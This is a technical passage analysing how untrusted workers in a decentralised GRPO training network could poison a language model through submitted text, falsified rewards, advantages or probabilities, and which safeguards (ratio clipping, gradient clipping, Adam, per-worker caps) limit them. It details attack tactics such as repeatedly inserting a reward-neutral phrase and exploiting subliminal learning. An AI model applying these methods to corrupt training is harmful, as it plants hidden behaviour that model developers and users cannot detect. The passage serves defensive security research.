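A completion's length can also affect its weight in the loss. The original GRPO loss averages over each completion separately, so a long completion has no more total weight than a short one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used set of changes to GRPO, instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. This gives longer-than-average completions more total weight (*HISPO*, 2026). INTELLECT-2 also used a token-level loss, so a completion of 32,000 tokens would count four times as much as one of 8,000 with the same advantage.

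### Ratio clipping

GRPO takes its clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The trainer ignores a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. INTELLECT-2 used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so a rewarded token's probability could grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step before the trainer ignored the token.

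At that rate, a token with a probability of one in a million needs $\ln(500{,}000)/\ln(1.2) \approx 72$ steps to reach one half. Some trainers allow growth by a factor of 1.28 per step, which shortens this to 54 steps. The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a phrase can grow faster. For example, a three-token phrase starts at one in a million if each token has a probability of one in a hundred after the previous one. All three probabilities can grow by a factor of 1.2 in the same step, so the phrase reaches one half in 24 steps.

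*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping limits a token's rise in proportion to its starting probability, so a token at 8% may gain only 1.6 percentage points. Common tokens can move much further. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token that falls from 99% to 80%. Its ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range, although the model's behaviour at that point has changed a lot. Clipping therefore slows an attacker who wants to add a new behaviour more than one who wants to disrupt a working one.

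The growth rate can exceed 1.2. The clip removes a token's own contribution to the gradient once the ratio is past the limit, but an update that starts below the limit can overshoot it. Nothing then brings the ratio back below the limit, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as a lack of corrective gradients. Other trajectories may also raise the same token's probability further.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ratio outside the clipping range keeps moving outward if the gradient of the whole batch points that way and the update is small enough. On the paper's benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, and ratios above 4 occurred on almost all the tasks, although the limit was 1.2. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later updates, can have the same effect. A malicious worker can supply the other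 trajectories that push a ratio outward by putting one phrase into its answers to many prompts.

If the trainer makes only one update per batch, ratio clipping never applies. The current policy is still the starting policy when the trainer computes the gradient, so every ratio is exactly 1. Blagoev and colleagues trained this way, so ratio clipping did not affect the attacks they measured. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per step, using 512 of the 4,096 completions in each. The first update couldn't trigger clipping, and the later ones triggered it only where earlier updates had moved the policy far enough.

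With more updates per batch, clipping affects rare tokens more often. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the spread of the ratio after a small update is roughly proportional to $1-\pi_y$, so it is larger for rare tokens. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, rare tokens produced much larger gradients than common ones when the policy had barely moved. When it had moved further, clipping removed so many rare tokens that common ones dominated the gradient. A trainer that reuses its batches heavily therefore gains some protection against unlikely text, but also learns less from unlikely text that is good.

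The ratio would protect the policy much better if the trainer had information about how each completion was produced. In principle, the denominator should be the probability that the actual source would write the token. An attacker who always inserts the same phrase writes each of its tokens with probability 1, so if the policy gives one of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the correct ratio is one in a million and the token should hardly count.

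This effect is a nuisance for researchers who train on text from other sources. *AIPO* (2026) notes that the gradient from unlikely outside tokens approaches zero, and *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) reports that models largely ignored unfamiliar tokens until its method gave them more weight. A trainer that treats the attacker's text as its own policy's output instead uses a ratio of 1, which gives the token a million times the correct weight.

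### Punished tokens

GRPO uses the smaller of $\rho\hat A$ and its clipped version, so clipping doesn't limit a token's weight $\rho|\hat A|$ when $\hat A$ is negative and $\rho$ exceeds 1.2. The unclipped value is then the smaller one, and the weight keeps growing with the ratio. Suppose a token starts the step at a probability of one in 10,000, and earlier updates raise it to one in 100. Its ratio is then 100, so a low-scoring completion that contains the token pushes it down with 100 times the weight it would have had at the start.

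This part of the standard calculation comes closest to letting a text-only worker scale its gradient, but it is hard to exploit. The token's probability has to rise sharply within one step, and a completion containing it has to score badly in a later update of the same step. The resulting update lowers the token's probability, so the worker can't use it to train the policy to produce that token. It could still help an availability attack, since a single very large update may damage the rest of the model.

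Jaghouar and colleagues ran into the problem without any attacker. During their tests, gradients spiked and models collapsed, particularly the larger ones, and they identified these unbounded ratios as a major cause. They added an upper bound $\delta$ on the ratio for negative advantages:

$$\min\big(\min(\rho,\delta)\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With $\delta = 4$, the weight of a punished token is at most $4 \times 3.87$, or about 15.5. Above the bound, the expression no longer depends on the policy, so the token contributes no gradient. A rewarded token's weight is at most $1.2 \times 3.87$, or about 4.6. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced the bound for stability, and training became significantly more stable, but the bound also removes most of what an attacker could exploit here.

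A worker can still choose which text the trainer punishes. Any text that fails the check, including sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, gets a negative advantage if other completions in the group pass. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without clipping on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, and training collapsed. At most 0.5% of the updates had lowered a punished token's probability by more than 0.5, and blocking just those was enough to keep training stable. The experiment used no malicious data, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause such updates.

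### Limits on the whole update

After adding up all the contributions, most trainers apply gradient-norm clipping. If the batch's gradient $g$ is longer than a maximum $c$, the trainer shrinks it to length $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

INTELLECT-2 used $c = 0.1$. Jaghouar and colleagues found that such a low threshold delayed the instabilities of large models without eliminating them.

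Gradient clipping acts on the summed gradient, so it shrinks the honest and malicious parts by the same factor. Suppose the clipping limit is 0.1, the honest completions contribute a vector of length 0.1, and the malicious ones contribute a vector of length 0.9 at right angles to it. Their sum has length 0.91, so the trainer scales both parts to about 11% of their size. The malicious part then has length 0.099 and the honest part 0.011, so the malicious part makes up almost the whole update. Norm bounding in federated learning limits each worker's update separately, so with the same limit it would have shortened only the malicious vector.

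The optimiser also limits how far each step moves the weights. Adam, which Blagoev and colleagues used, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient stays constant, the weight moves by the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. At INTELLECT-2's learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$, a plain gradient step after norm clipping would have length at most $3\times10^{-8}$. If Adam moved all 32 billion weights by the full learning rate, the step would have length 0.05. With Adam, norm clipping therefore mainly keeps one unusual batch from counting far more than earlier ones.

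Adam can even help a targeted attack. A weight that honest completions rarely affect has a small average squared gradient, so a small but persistent malicious gradient can move it by nearly the full learning rate. How often this happens depends on how much noise honest completions add to that weight's gradient.

Some trainers also penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. INTELLECT-2 gave this penalty a weight of 0.001. Blagoev and colleagues tried weights of 0.01 and 0.1 and found that the penalty gave little protection against an attack but made honest training worse.

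### A worker with 1% of the groups

Each INTELLECT-2 step used 256 groups, each made up of 16 responses to one prompt. In a network with these settings, where the trainer computes all rewards and advantages, a worker who writes 1% of the groups supplies an average of 2.56 groups per step, or about 41 of the 4,096 responses. If every group's gradient has the same length, the worker contributes 1% of the summed lengths. If all the honest gradients also pointed the same way and the worker's pointed in the opposite direction, the update would be 2% shorter than if the worker had been honest.

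Its share increases once the trainer discards groups in which every completion earned the same reward. Jaghouar and colleagues did this and continued to collect completions until the batch was full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same procedure in DAPO. The attacker can make sure that all its groups survive by including both right and wrong answers. If a share $h$ of honest groups survives, a worker who writes a share $s$ of all groups ends up with

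$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)h}$$

of the batch. With $s = 1\%$ and $h = 30\%$, that is 1/30.7, or about 3.3%. The worker now supplies about 8 of the 256 groups, roughly one in each of the eight updates. If only 10% of honest groups survive, its share is 9.2%.

The discarded groups would have contributed almost nothing, so the attacker's weight relative to the useful honest groups was already about 1 to 30 before filtering. Refilling the batch increases the absolute contributions of the attacker and the honest groups by the same factor, because the discarded groups' near-zero terms no longer dilute the average. The 30% survival rate is an assumption, and in INTELLECT-2 the length penalty would have made exact ties in the total reward rare.

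The worker can raise its share of the update further in other ways. With a token-level loss, completions four times as long as the honest ones would raise it from 3.3% to 11.9%. A worker that wrote the whole group could give all 16 completions the same length penalty, which would disappear when the trainer subtracts the mean. A group with equal numbers of successes and failures has about twice the total weight of an honest group with one success in 16. Unexpected tokens add another factor, which depends on the model. So a worker that supplies 1% of the groups can contribute more than 1% of the update, and the formulas give no fixed maximum for its share.

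A worker who submits only text is still far weaker than one who can scale a gradient. In the federated example with 100 workers, one submission of length 500 moved the model five times the length of an honest update. If the text-only worker contributes 3.3% of each step and the honest gradients don't oppose it, it needs about 150 steps to cover five times the length of a normal step. At INTELLECT-2's pace of about 22 minutes per step, that would take a little over two days. The worker would also have to keep finding text that produced gradients in the direction it wanted, which a gradient attacker could submit directly.

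### When the worker reports some of the numbers

Several of these caps disappear if the trainer accepts numbers from the worker. False rewards weaken the caps least. If the trainer still computes the advantages, no advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16, whatever rewards the worker reports. But the worker no longer has to write correct answers, because it can give any text the highest reward.

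A worker who submits false advantages can ignore the requirement that a group's advantages sum to zero. When the trainer computes the advantages, the positive ones in a group of 16 add up to at most 8. A worker who reports 3.87 for every completion gets a total of 62, nearly eight times as much, even though each value would pass a check against the normal maximum.

A worker can increase a token's weight by understating its reported probability $q$, which raises the ratio. In a failing completion, the standard objective sets no limit on the increase, so the worker regains much of the power to scale a gradient, but only to make text less likely. A bound of $\delta = 4$ stops this. For a rewarded token, the clip would discard any ratio above 1.2, so the worker gains more by overstating $q$. If it reports ten times the true probability, the ratio starts at 0.1. This lowers the token's weight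 at first, but lets its probability grow twelvefold before the clip discards the token.

INTELLECT-2 avoided this problem by recomputing the probabilities on the trainer's side, because the workers' software produced numerically unstable ones. But Qi and colleagues found that training collapsed when they measured the policy's movement from recomputed probabilities and stayed stable when they used those from the machine that generated the text. A network of untrusted workers therefore has to choose between stable training and probabilities that a worker can't falsify.

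### Capping each worker's gradient

A trainer that computes every gradient can also apply norm bounding itself. It would compute the gradient from one worker's completions at a time, scale it down if it exceeds a maximum length, and add it to the total. Unlike a federated server that receives encrypted submissions, the trainer can measure the length directly. In the example with vectors of 0.9 and 0.1, capping the malicious worker's gradient at 0.1 would make the two parts equal. The cap would apply whether the gradient was large because of long completions, unexpected tokens or unusual stretching inside the network, and the trainer wouldn't need to know which.

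Hong and colleagues tested a stricter version on classifiers, with a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. It halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels. It also prevented a targeted attack that used one poisoned example. An attack that used many still worked, but needed more of them. The method did little against the strongest availability attack they tried.

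For a large language model, separate gradients take extra computation and memory. The trainer also has to identify which completions come from the same worker, since an attacker with ten identities would get ten times the allowance. As in federated learning, the cap does not restrict the gradient's direction.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised advantage | One completion's weight, to $\sqrt{G-1}$; the average absolute weight in a group, to 1 | Which text succeeds or fails; the effect of tiny reward differences |
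| Softmax | One token's gradient at the scores, to $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi_y)$ | The gradient's length in the weights; the choice of unexpected tokens |
| Averaging over each completion | The extra weight of long completions | Everything else about the text; a token-level loss removes this limit |
| Ratio clipping | Further gain from a token that has already moved by $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the step | The first update in each step; overshoot; pushes from other trajectories |
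| Upper bound $\delta$ | The weight of a punished token whose probability has risen | Ratios up to $\delta$; which text the trainer punishes |
| Gradient-norm clipping | The length of the whole batch's gradient | How much of it comes from each worker |
| Adam | The change in each weight per update | Which weights change; small, persistent pushes on quiet weights |
| Cap on each worker's gradient | The length of one worker's contribution | Its direction; the number of identities an attacker has |

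## Theory: which updates can be reached through data alone

A worker who sends text, unlike one who sends gradients, can only choose update directions that are the gradient of some text. In one family of simple systems, this restriction does not ultimately limit what the attacker can achieve.

### Where data can match any gradient

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each user $n$ trains a model $\theta_n$ of their own and all users share a global model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

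$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n \lambda\,\lVert \rho - \theta_n\rVert^2$$

The first sum fits each user's model to that user's data $D_n$, and the second keeps the users' models close to the global one. In every round, each user reports the gradient $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$, and the server uses the total of these gradients to update $\rho$.

By the theorem, for any target model, a single attacker can steer the global model $\rho$ to the target with convergent false gradients if and only if it can bring $\rho$ arbitrarily close to the target with false data while computing everything else honestly. The theorem holds when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the learning rate is constant, and any user who supplies enough data consistent with a preferred model is guaranteed to get that model back, whatever the other users submit.

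The proof uses what Farhadkhani and colleagues call a model attack, where the attacker fixes its own $\theta_s$ at a false value and otherwise follows the protocol. Suppose the false gradients settle at $g_\infty$ when $\rho$ reaches the target $\rho^\dagger$. A false model $\theta_s = \rho^\dagger - g_\infty/2\lambda$ would produce this gradient at the target. The attacker then answers many queries as the false model would and submits the answers as its data. By the recovery guarantee, training on these data gives back the false model or one very close to it. The converse is easier, since a worker who may send any gradient can send the ones that false data would produce.

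In a model with one parameter and $\lambda = 1/2$, each user reports $\rho - \theta_n$. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their models stay at 0, and the attacker wants $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 1$ the honest gradients sum to 10, so the attacker has to report −10 to cancel them, as a user whose model was at 11 would. It therefore submits data that fit a parameter of 11, and the average of ten 0s and one 11 is 1. The attacker overcomes the averaging with extreme data instead of the large vector a gradient attacker would send.

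The amount of data this takes depends on the other users' data and on how close the attacker wants to get, and the theorem doesn't give it in advance. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single data point is enough, but its inputs must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number. A simple outlier check might therefore catch it. With inputs of ordinary size, the number of points needed grows with the square of the number of users.

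The equivalence also doesn't mean that either attack is strong. If the penalty is proportional to distance rather than squared distance, no user's gradient can be longer than $\lambda$, which limits both attacks equally. The theorem also covers only where training ends up, so it gives no data-only equivalent of replacing a model in one round.

Almost none of the conditions hold for a language model trained with GRPO. The loss is not convex, and the recovery guarantee fails because swapping two neurons in a network gives different weights that compute the same function, so the data do not determine a single set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues can extend their result to the last layer of a network whose other layers are frozen, provided the attacker can find inputs that produce any internal representation it chooses. Their guarantee also relies on a loss that sums over examples, so that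 a user who sends more data has more influence, whereas a GRPO trainer averages over a batch and keeps no separate model for each worker. Adam changes the effective learning rate of every weight during training, and there is no reason to expect a worker's gradients to converge while the policy and the prompts keep changing.

Even for convex losses, the equivalence doesn't carry over to performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyzes stability, meaning how much a trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. With $f$ malicious workers among $n$, poisoned data worsen stability by an amount of order $f/(n-f)$. Arbitrary messages worsen it by at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when a third or more of the workers are malicious. With 40 malicious workers out of 100, these are 0.67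 and 1.41, ignoring constant factors. Part of the gap arises because the malicious workers in the proof watch the honest messages and react when a single example changes. Poisoners with fixed data can't do this, though a trajectory-only worker could to some extent. The rest arises because a poisoned gradient must still be the gradient of the loss on some data, which is also true for trajectories.

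### What a worker can reach in one step

Outside convex problems, a more direct approach is to ask which gradients a worker can produce at the current weights. Bouaziz and colleagues describe the answer as nested sets. The outermost set, available to a gradient attacker, contains every vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The set inside it contains the gradients of all data the system accepts. If a trajectory network could also ensure that each completion came from the policy, the worker's set would be smaller still.

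Bouaziz and colleagues count degrees of freedom to show how much smaller the set of data gradients may be than the set of all gradients. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so for a given label, one image can produce at most a 3,072-dimensional family of gradients. The gradient of a network with a million weights has a million dimensions. An attacker who sends several images gets more freedom, and 326 images contain about as many numbers as this network has weights. But the count is only an upper limit, because pixel values have a fixed range and the network's non-linear layers restrict the gradients further. The attacker also can't tell beforehand whether any image produces the gradient it wants.

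The attacker doesn't need to match its target update exactly. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss it wants to reduce, a step $-\alpha g$ changes that loss by about $-\alpha\, g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$, so any gradient $g$ at less than a right angle to $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ helps if the step is small. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) attacks image classifiers this way, altering correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of one mislabelled target image. It does not try to match that gradient's length, because gradient lengths vary too much during training. The number of dimensions missing from the set of reachable gradients therefore matters less than whether the set contains a gradient at less than a right angle to $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$.

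For some simple models the set has an exact description. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a target model $w$ reachable if poisoned data can cancel the clean data's gradient at $w$, so that training would stop there. In least-squares regression, data can produce any gradient, and even a tiny share of poison can reach any target. In logistic regression, which predicts yes or no, the average gradient of any dataset has to satisfy

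$$w\cdot g \ge -0.28$$

Examples that the model gets badly wrong can pull its weights toward zero with unlimited force, but no example can push them further from zero with a force of more than 0.28. If the clean data pull toward zero with a force of 0.028 at the target weights, the attacker must add poison equal to at least 10% of the clean data, and if the force is 0.28, at least as much poison as clean data. No smaller amount of poison can reach the target. These thresholds assume that the attacker can choose inputs of any size, which a worker who submits text can't do.

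### Tokens and central rewards

An attacker can compute which small change to a pixel would improve an attack, but a token can't be changed slightly, so for text the attacker has to search among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a completion of 32,000 tokens can carry at most about 69 kilobytes of information. A worker who writes 41 such completions per step, or 1% of a step at INTELLECT-2's settings, can submit at most 2.8 megabytes, whereas the gradient of a model of INTELLECT-2's size takes up 128 gigabytes. The number of possible texts is still astronomical, and the obstacle is finding a good one in the few minutes before the weights change.

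The trainer's rewards restrict the worker more, since they determine the sign of each completion's contribution. Because a group's successes and failures have equal and opposite combined weights, a group with a share $p$ of successes contributes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g_{\text{success}} - \bar g_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the completions' log-probability. A group written by one worker can therefore push the policy only toward its successes and away from its failures. If the trainer computes the rewards, the worker can't swap the two.

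A worker who reports its own rewards can steer the shared policy toward a target, but the amount of tampering this takes depends on the environment. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition under which the total tampering can grow more slowly than the number of episodes, for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The condition is that some permitted change to the rewards makes the target policy strictly better than every alternative in the states it visits, while leaving the rewards it receives there unchanged. In environments that don't meet this condition, the tampering needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no defences.

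With central rewards, the attacker can't change which policies are best, but usually many policies are equally good. A checker that looks only at the final answer to an arithmetic problem gives the same reward whether or not the explanation recommends a particular brand of calculator. Honest completions with and without the recommendation score the same, so on average they don't push the policy toward or away from it. But if the attacker's successes contain the recommendation and its failures don't, the difference in the formula points toward the recommendation, so central rewards protect only the behavior that the reward measures.

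### Imitation instead of replacement

For a completion with a positive advantage, the trainer's update is weighted supervised training on that completion. Supervised training minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ on a supplied text $y$, so its update is proportional to $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the same vector that GRPO multiplies by $\hat A$.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, show that this is more than a coincidence of notation. They derive the group-relative update, without the division by the standard deviation, and never assume that the policy wrote the completions. They begin with a policy that should earn a high reward without moving far from the current one. For the ideal solution, the difference in reward between any two completions fixes how much their relative probability should change. Penalising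 violations of this rule on the completions at hand, and taking one gradient step, gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

for $K$ completions from any source. So a trainer can learn from outside text, but whoever chooses the text influences where training ends. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with a policy that has only three possible actions and learns from a fixed source. In the long run, the push on each action's score is the source's probability of choosing the action times the amount by which its reward beats the source's average. Suppose the actions earn 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the source picks them 5%, 60% and 35% of the time. The average reward is 0.53, and the pushes are about 0.02, 0.16 and −0.19. The policy settles on the second action, although the first earns more and every reward was honest.

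A worker can exploit this over many rounds. Suppose a phrase has no effect on the reward and starts at a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that a step made up entirely of the attacker's text would raise the phrase's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it appears) by 1 while the phrase is rare. An attacker with 3.3% of the update then raises them by about 0.033 per step, and the phrase reaches a probability of one half after about 450 steps, or a week at INTELLECT-2's pace. Model replacement would do the same in one round. The increase of 1 is only an illustration, but for small updates the number of steps is inversely proportional to the attacker's share.

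A replacement attacker can install any set of weights, but a worker who sends text for the model to imitate can teach only behaviour that appears in completions to the prompts it receives. If the trainer sets the prompts, the worker can't pair a secret trigger in the prompt with a response unless those prompts already contain the trigger.

### A pull toward the attacker's weights

Training on another model's text can nevertheless change more than the text would suggest. Suppose the attacker has trained its own model from the current policy, with a difference in weights of $\delta$. This is the vector that a replacement attacker would scale up and submit. If the attacker's model writes the completions instead, all with the same positive weight, their average gradient for small $\delta$ is approximately

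$$F\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)^{\top}\big]$$

The product $\delta\cdot F\delta$ is the average of $(\delta\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y))^2$, which can't be negative. So on average, the policy's weights never move away from the attacker's, and normally move partly toward them, whatever the prompts are about.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind to explain subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output never mentions the trait. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Workers in a trajectory network can easily meet this condition because they receive the policy's weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first training step. But a worker that gets new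 weights at every step could retrain its teacher from them each time, if it has enough compute.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They gave small language models a preference for an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on the sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median rise among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A shared start therefore isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference. Skills can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions,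 and a student from the same base model that trained on the answers became better at counting letters. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

These students trained only on the teacher's output, whereas a worker supplies a small part of each batch. GRPO also weakens the pull toward the teacher, because the teacher's completions must outscore others in their group to get a positive advantage. The alignment also holds only on average. For a related method, in which the student writes text and the teacher grades it, *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows that a step on one sampled token may move the probabilities of other tokens away from the teacher's.

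### Guarantees for corrupted trajectories

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also gives results on how much any attacker of this kind can harm a learner. Its attacker can corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of all training episodes. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, sees everything that has happened so far, and can set both the rewards and what happens next in those episodes. This makes it stronger than a worker whose rewards the trainer computes.

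They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose expected return is less than $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ below the best policy's, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of episodes the attacker corrupts and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gap is $\varepsilon/2$ of the highest possible return, or 0.5% when the attacker corrupts 1% of episodes. The natural policy gradient, an older relative of PPO, achieves a gap proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the false rewards also stay between 0 and 1. If the false rewards are unlimited, a version that filters outliers still achieves a gap proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At 1% corruption, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is about 0.32, before constants.

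For a language model, the constants are too large for these guarantees to be useful. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound contains the square root of the number of possible actions. With 150,000 tokens to choose from, this factor is 387, so when $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, the bound is 39 times further constants. The proofs also assume that expected returns are a linear function of known features and that training can start from a wide enough range of situations.

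More importantly, the guarantees limit only the loss of reward. They would restrict an availability attack, but even a perfect guarantee of this type would not prevent a targeted attack that keeps every answer correct, because such an attack doesn't reduce the policy's reward.

### Text the policy really sampled

A network might use proofs that the submitted text came from the policy to confine workers to the innermost set. Softmax gives every string some probability, so these proofs don't rule out any particular text. But the less likely a text is, the more samples a worker will typically have to draw before it turns up.

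A worker who samples honestly can still choose what to send. Suppose it draws $N$ completions and submits the one it likes best by its own criterion. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a limit on how far the resulting distribution can be from the policy's, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This 2024 paper's bound is

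$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If we rank all completions by the worker's criterion on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary sample's rank $u$ is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of $N$ samples has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives the formula. For $N = 16$, the bound is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm). When the policy has only a few likely completions, the true divergence can be much smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that accounts for this.

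If a share $q$ of the policy's completions show a behaviour, a worker that draws 16 completions finds at least one example with probability $1-(1-q)^{16}$. By submitting an example whenever it finds one, the worker raises a 10% behaviour to 81% of what it sends and a 1% behaviour to 15%, but a one-in-a-million behaviour only to 16 in a million. To submit that rare behaviour routinely, the worker would need to draw about a million completions for each one it sends, whereas a worker allowed to write its own text could write an example directly.

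An attacker who can only choose among genuine examples can still do serious damage. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in an image classifier by selecting unaltered training images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, the backdoor worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for poisoned images. But this attacker controlled the contents of the training batches, not just a small share of each.

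The bound of 1.8 nats applies to the text submitted in one round, measured against the policy at that moment. It does not limit the size of the resulting update or how far the policy moves over many updates, because the worker's next samples come from the policy it has already influenced. In the extreme case where the policy learns to reproduce the selected text exactly each time, a behaviour that starts at 1% rises to 15% after one round and 92% after two. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model retrained repeatedly on selected samples of its own output converges to whatever the selection favours most. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) requires only that the most favoured outputs start with a positive probability.

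One worker among many moves the policy far more slowly. If its selected text makes up 3.3% of what the policy learns to reproduce, a rare behaviour becomes about 1.5 times as common each round, instead of 16 times. At that rate, the behaviour would take 23 rounds to go from one in a million to 1%. It would take considerably more GRPO steps, since each step moves the policy only part of the way toward the text in its batch.

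## Experiments that run data attacks and gradient attacks side by side

Data can produce only some of the gradients that a gradient attacker can send, but we can't tell from the theory how much damage this limit prevents in a real neural network. Bouaziz and colleagues measured this with a data attacker that could respond to the current weights at every step, as gradient attackers usually can.

### Image classifiers under equal conditions

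The network had 1.6 million weights and was trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR10, and the network reached about 67% without an attack. The attacker added its own messages to every batch, which made up between 1% and 48% of the total.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested three attacks. Gradient ascent tries to make the batch's combined gradient point opposite to the honest one. The orthogonal attack tries to make it perpendicular to the honest one, so that training stalls. The shift attack adapts Baruch and colleagues' method, which moves every value by a multiple of its standard deviation. Here the attacker picks the multiple that disturbs the aggregate most. A gradient attacker submits the resulting vector. A data attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels of images until their gradient comes close to that vector.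 The trainer then computes the gradients itself, as it would in a trajectory-only system.

With plain averaging, all three gradient attacks held accuracy at about 10% under both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the batch. The data attacks had mixed results. At 1% under SGD, the shift attack made three of four runs diverge, which left the model useless. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most.

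Gradient length probably explains much of this. To reverse an average with 1% of the batch, the attacker's gradient has to be more than 99 times as long as the honest average. A gradient attacker can send such a vector, but a data attacker has to find images that produce it. Two of the attacks search for images that reduce the cosine of the angle between the combined gradient and the honest one, but adjusting an image barely changes that cosine. For example, if a poisoned gradient is as long as the honest average and at right angles to it, a 1% share turns the combined gradient by only 0.6 degrees, and the cosine is still 0.99995. The shift attack instead measures the distance to one particular vector, so it gets a useful signal from the start.

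Under Adam, the data attacks slowed this network's training but didn't prevent it. Without an attack, the network reached its best accuracy, 67.1%, after four passes through the training data. With 1% poisoned images, it needed five or six passes and lost less than one percentage point. With 20%, gradient ascent delayed the best result to the 34th pass and lowered it to 61.2%. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a few enormous gradients can't move the weights far. The gradient attackers overcame this by outweighing the honest messages at every step, which made Adam move steadily in the wrong direction.

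Adam didn't protect every network. When Bouaziz and colleagues replaced the network with a small vision transformer, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack made it useless through images alone, although the attacks needed a much larger share of the batch. Language models are also transformers, usually trained with Adam or a close relative, so the first network's resistance may not carry over to them.

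The same experiments tested Multi-Krum, set to tolerate attackers who supply up to 10% of the batch. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached under gradient attacks and how often Multi-Krum accepted the poisoned images in the corresponding data attacks.

| Attacker's share of the batch | Accuracy, gradient ascent sent as gradients | Accuracy, shift attack sent as gradients | Images accepted, gradient ascent | Images accepted, shift attack |
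|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.1% | 41.7% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 15.0% | 0.02% | 91% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 91% | 87% |

Multi-Krum rejected almost all the images made for gradient ascent until the attacker's share exceeded Multi-Krum's 10% tolerance. It accepted more than 90% of the images made for the shift attack, whose gradients resemble honest ones by design. At a 5% share, these images greatly reduced the model's accuracy. However, some attacks with high acceptance rates did little harm.

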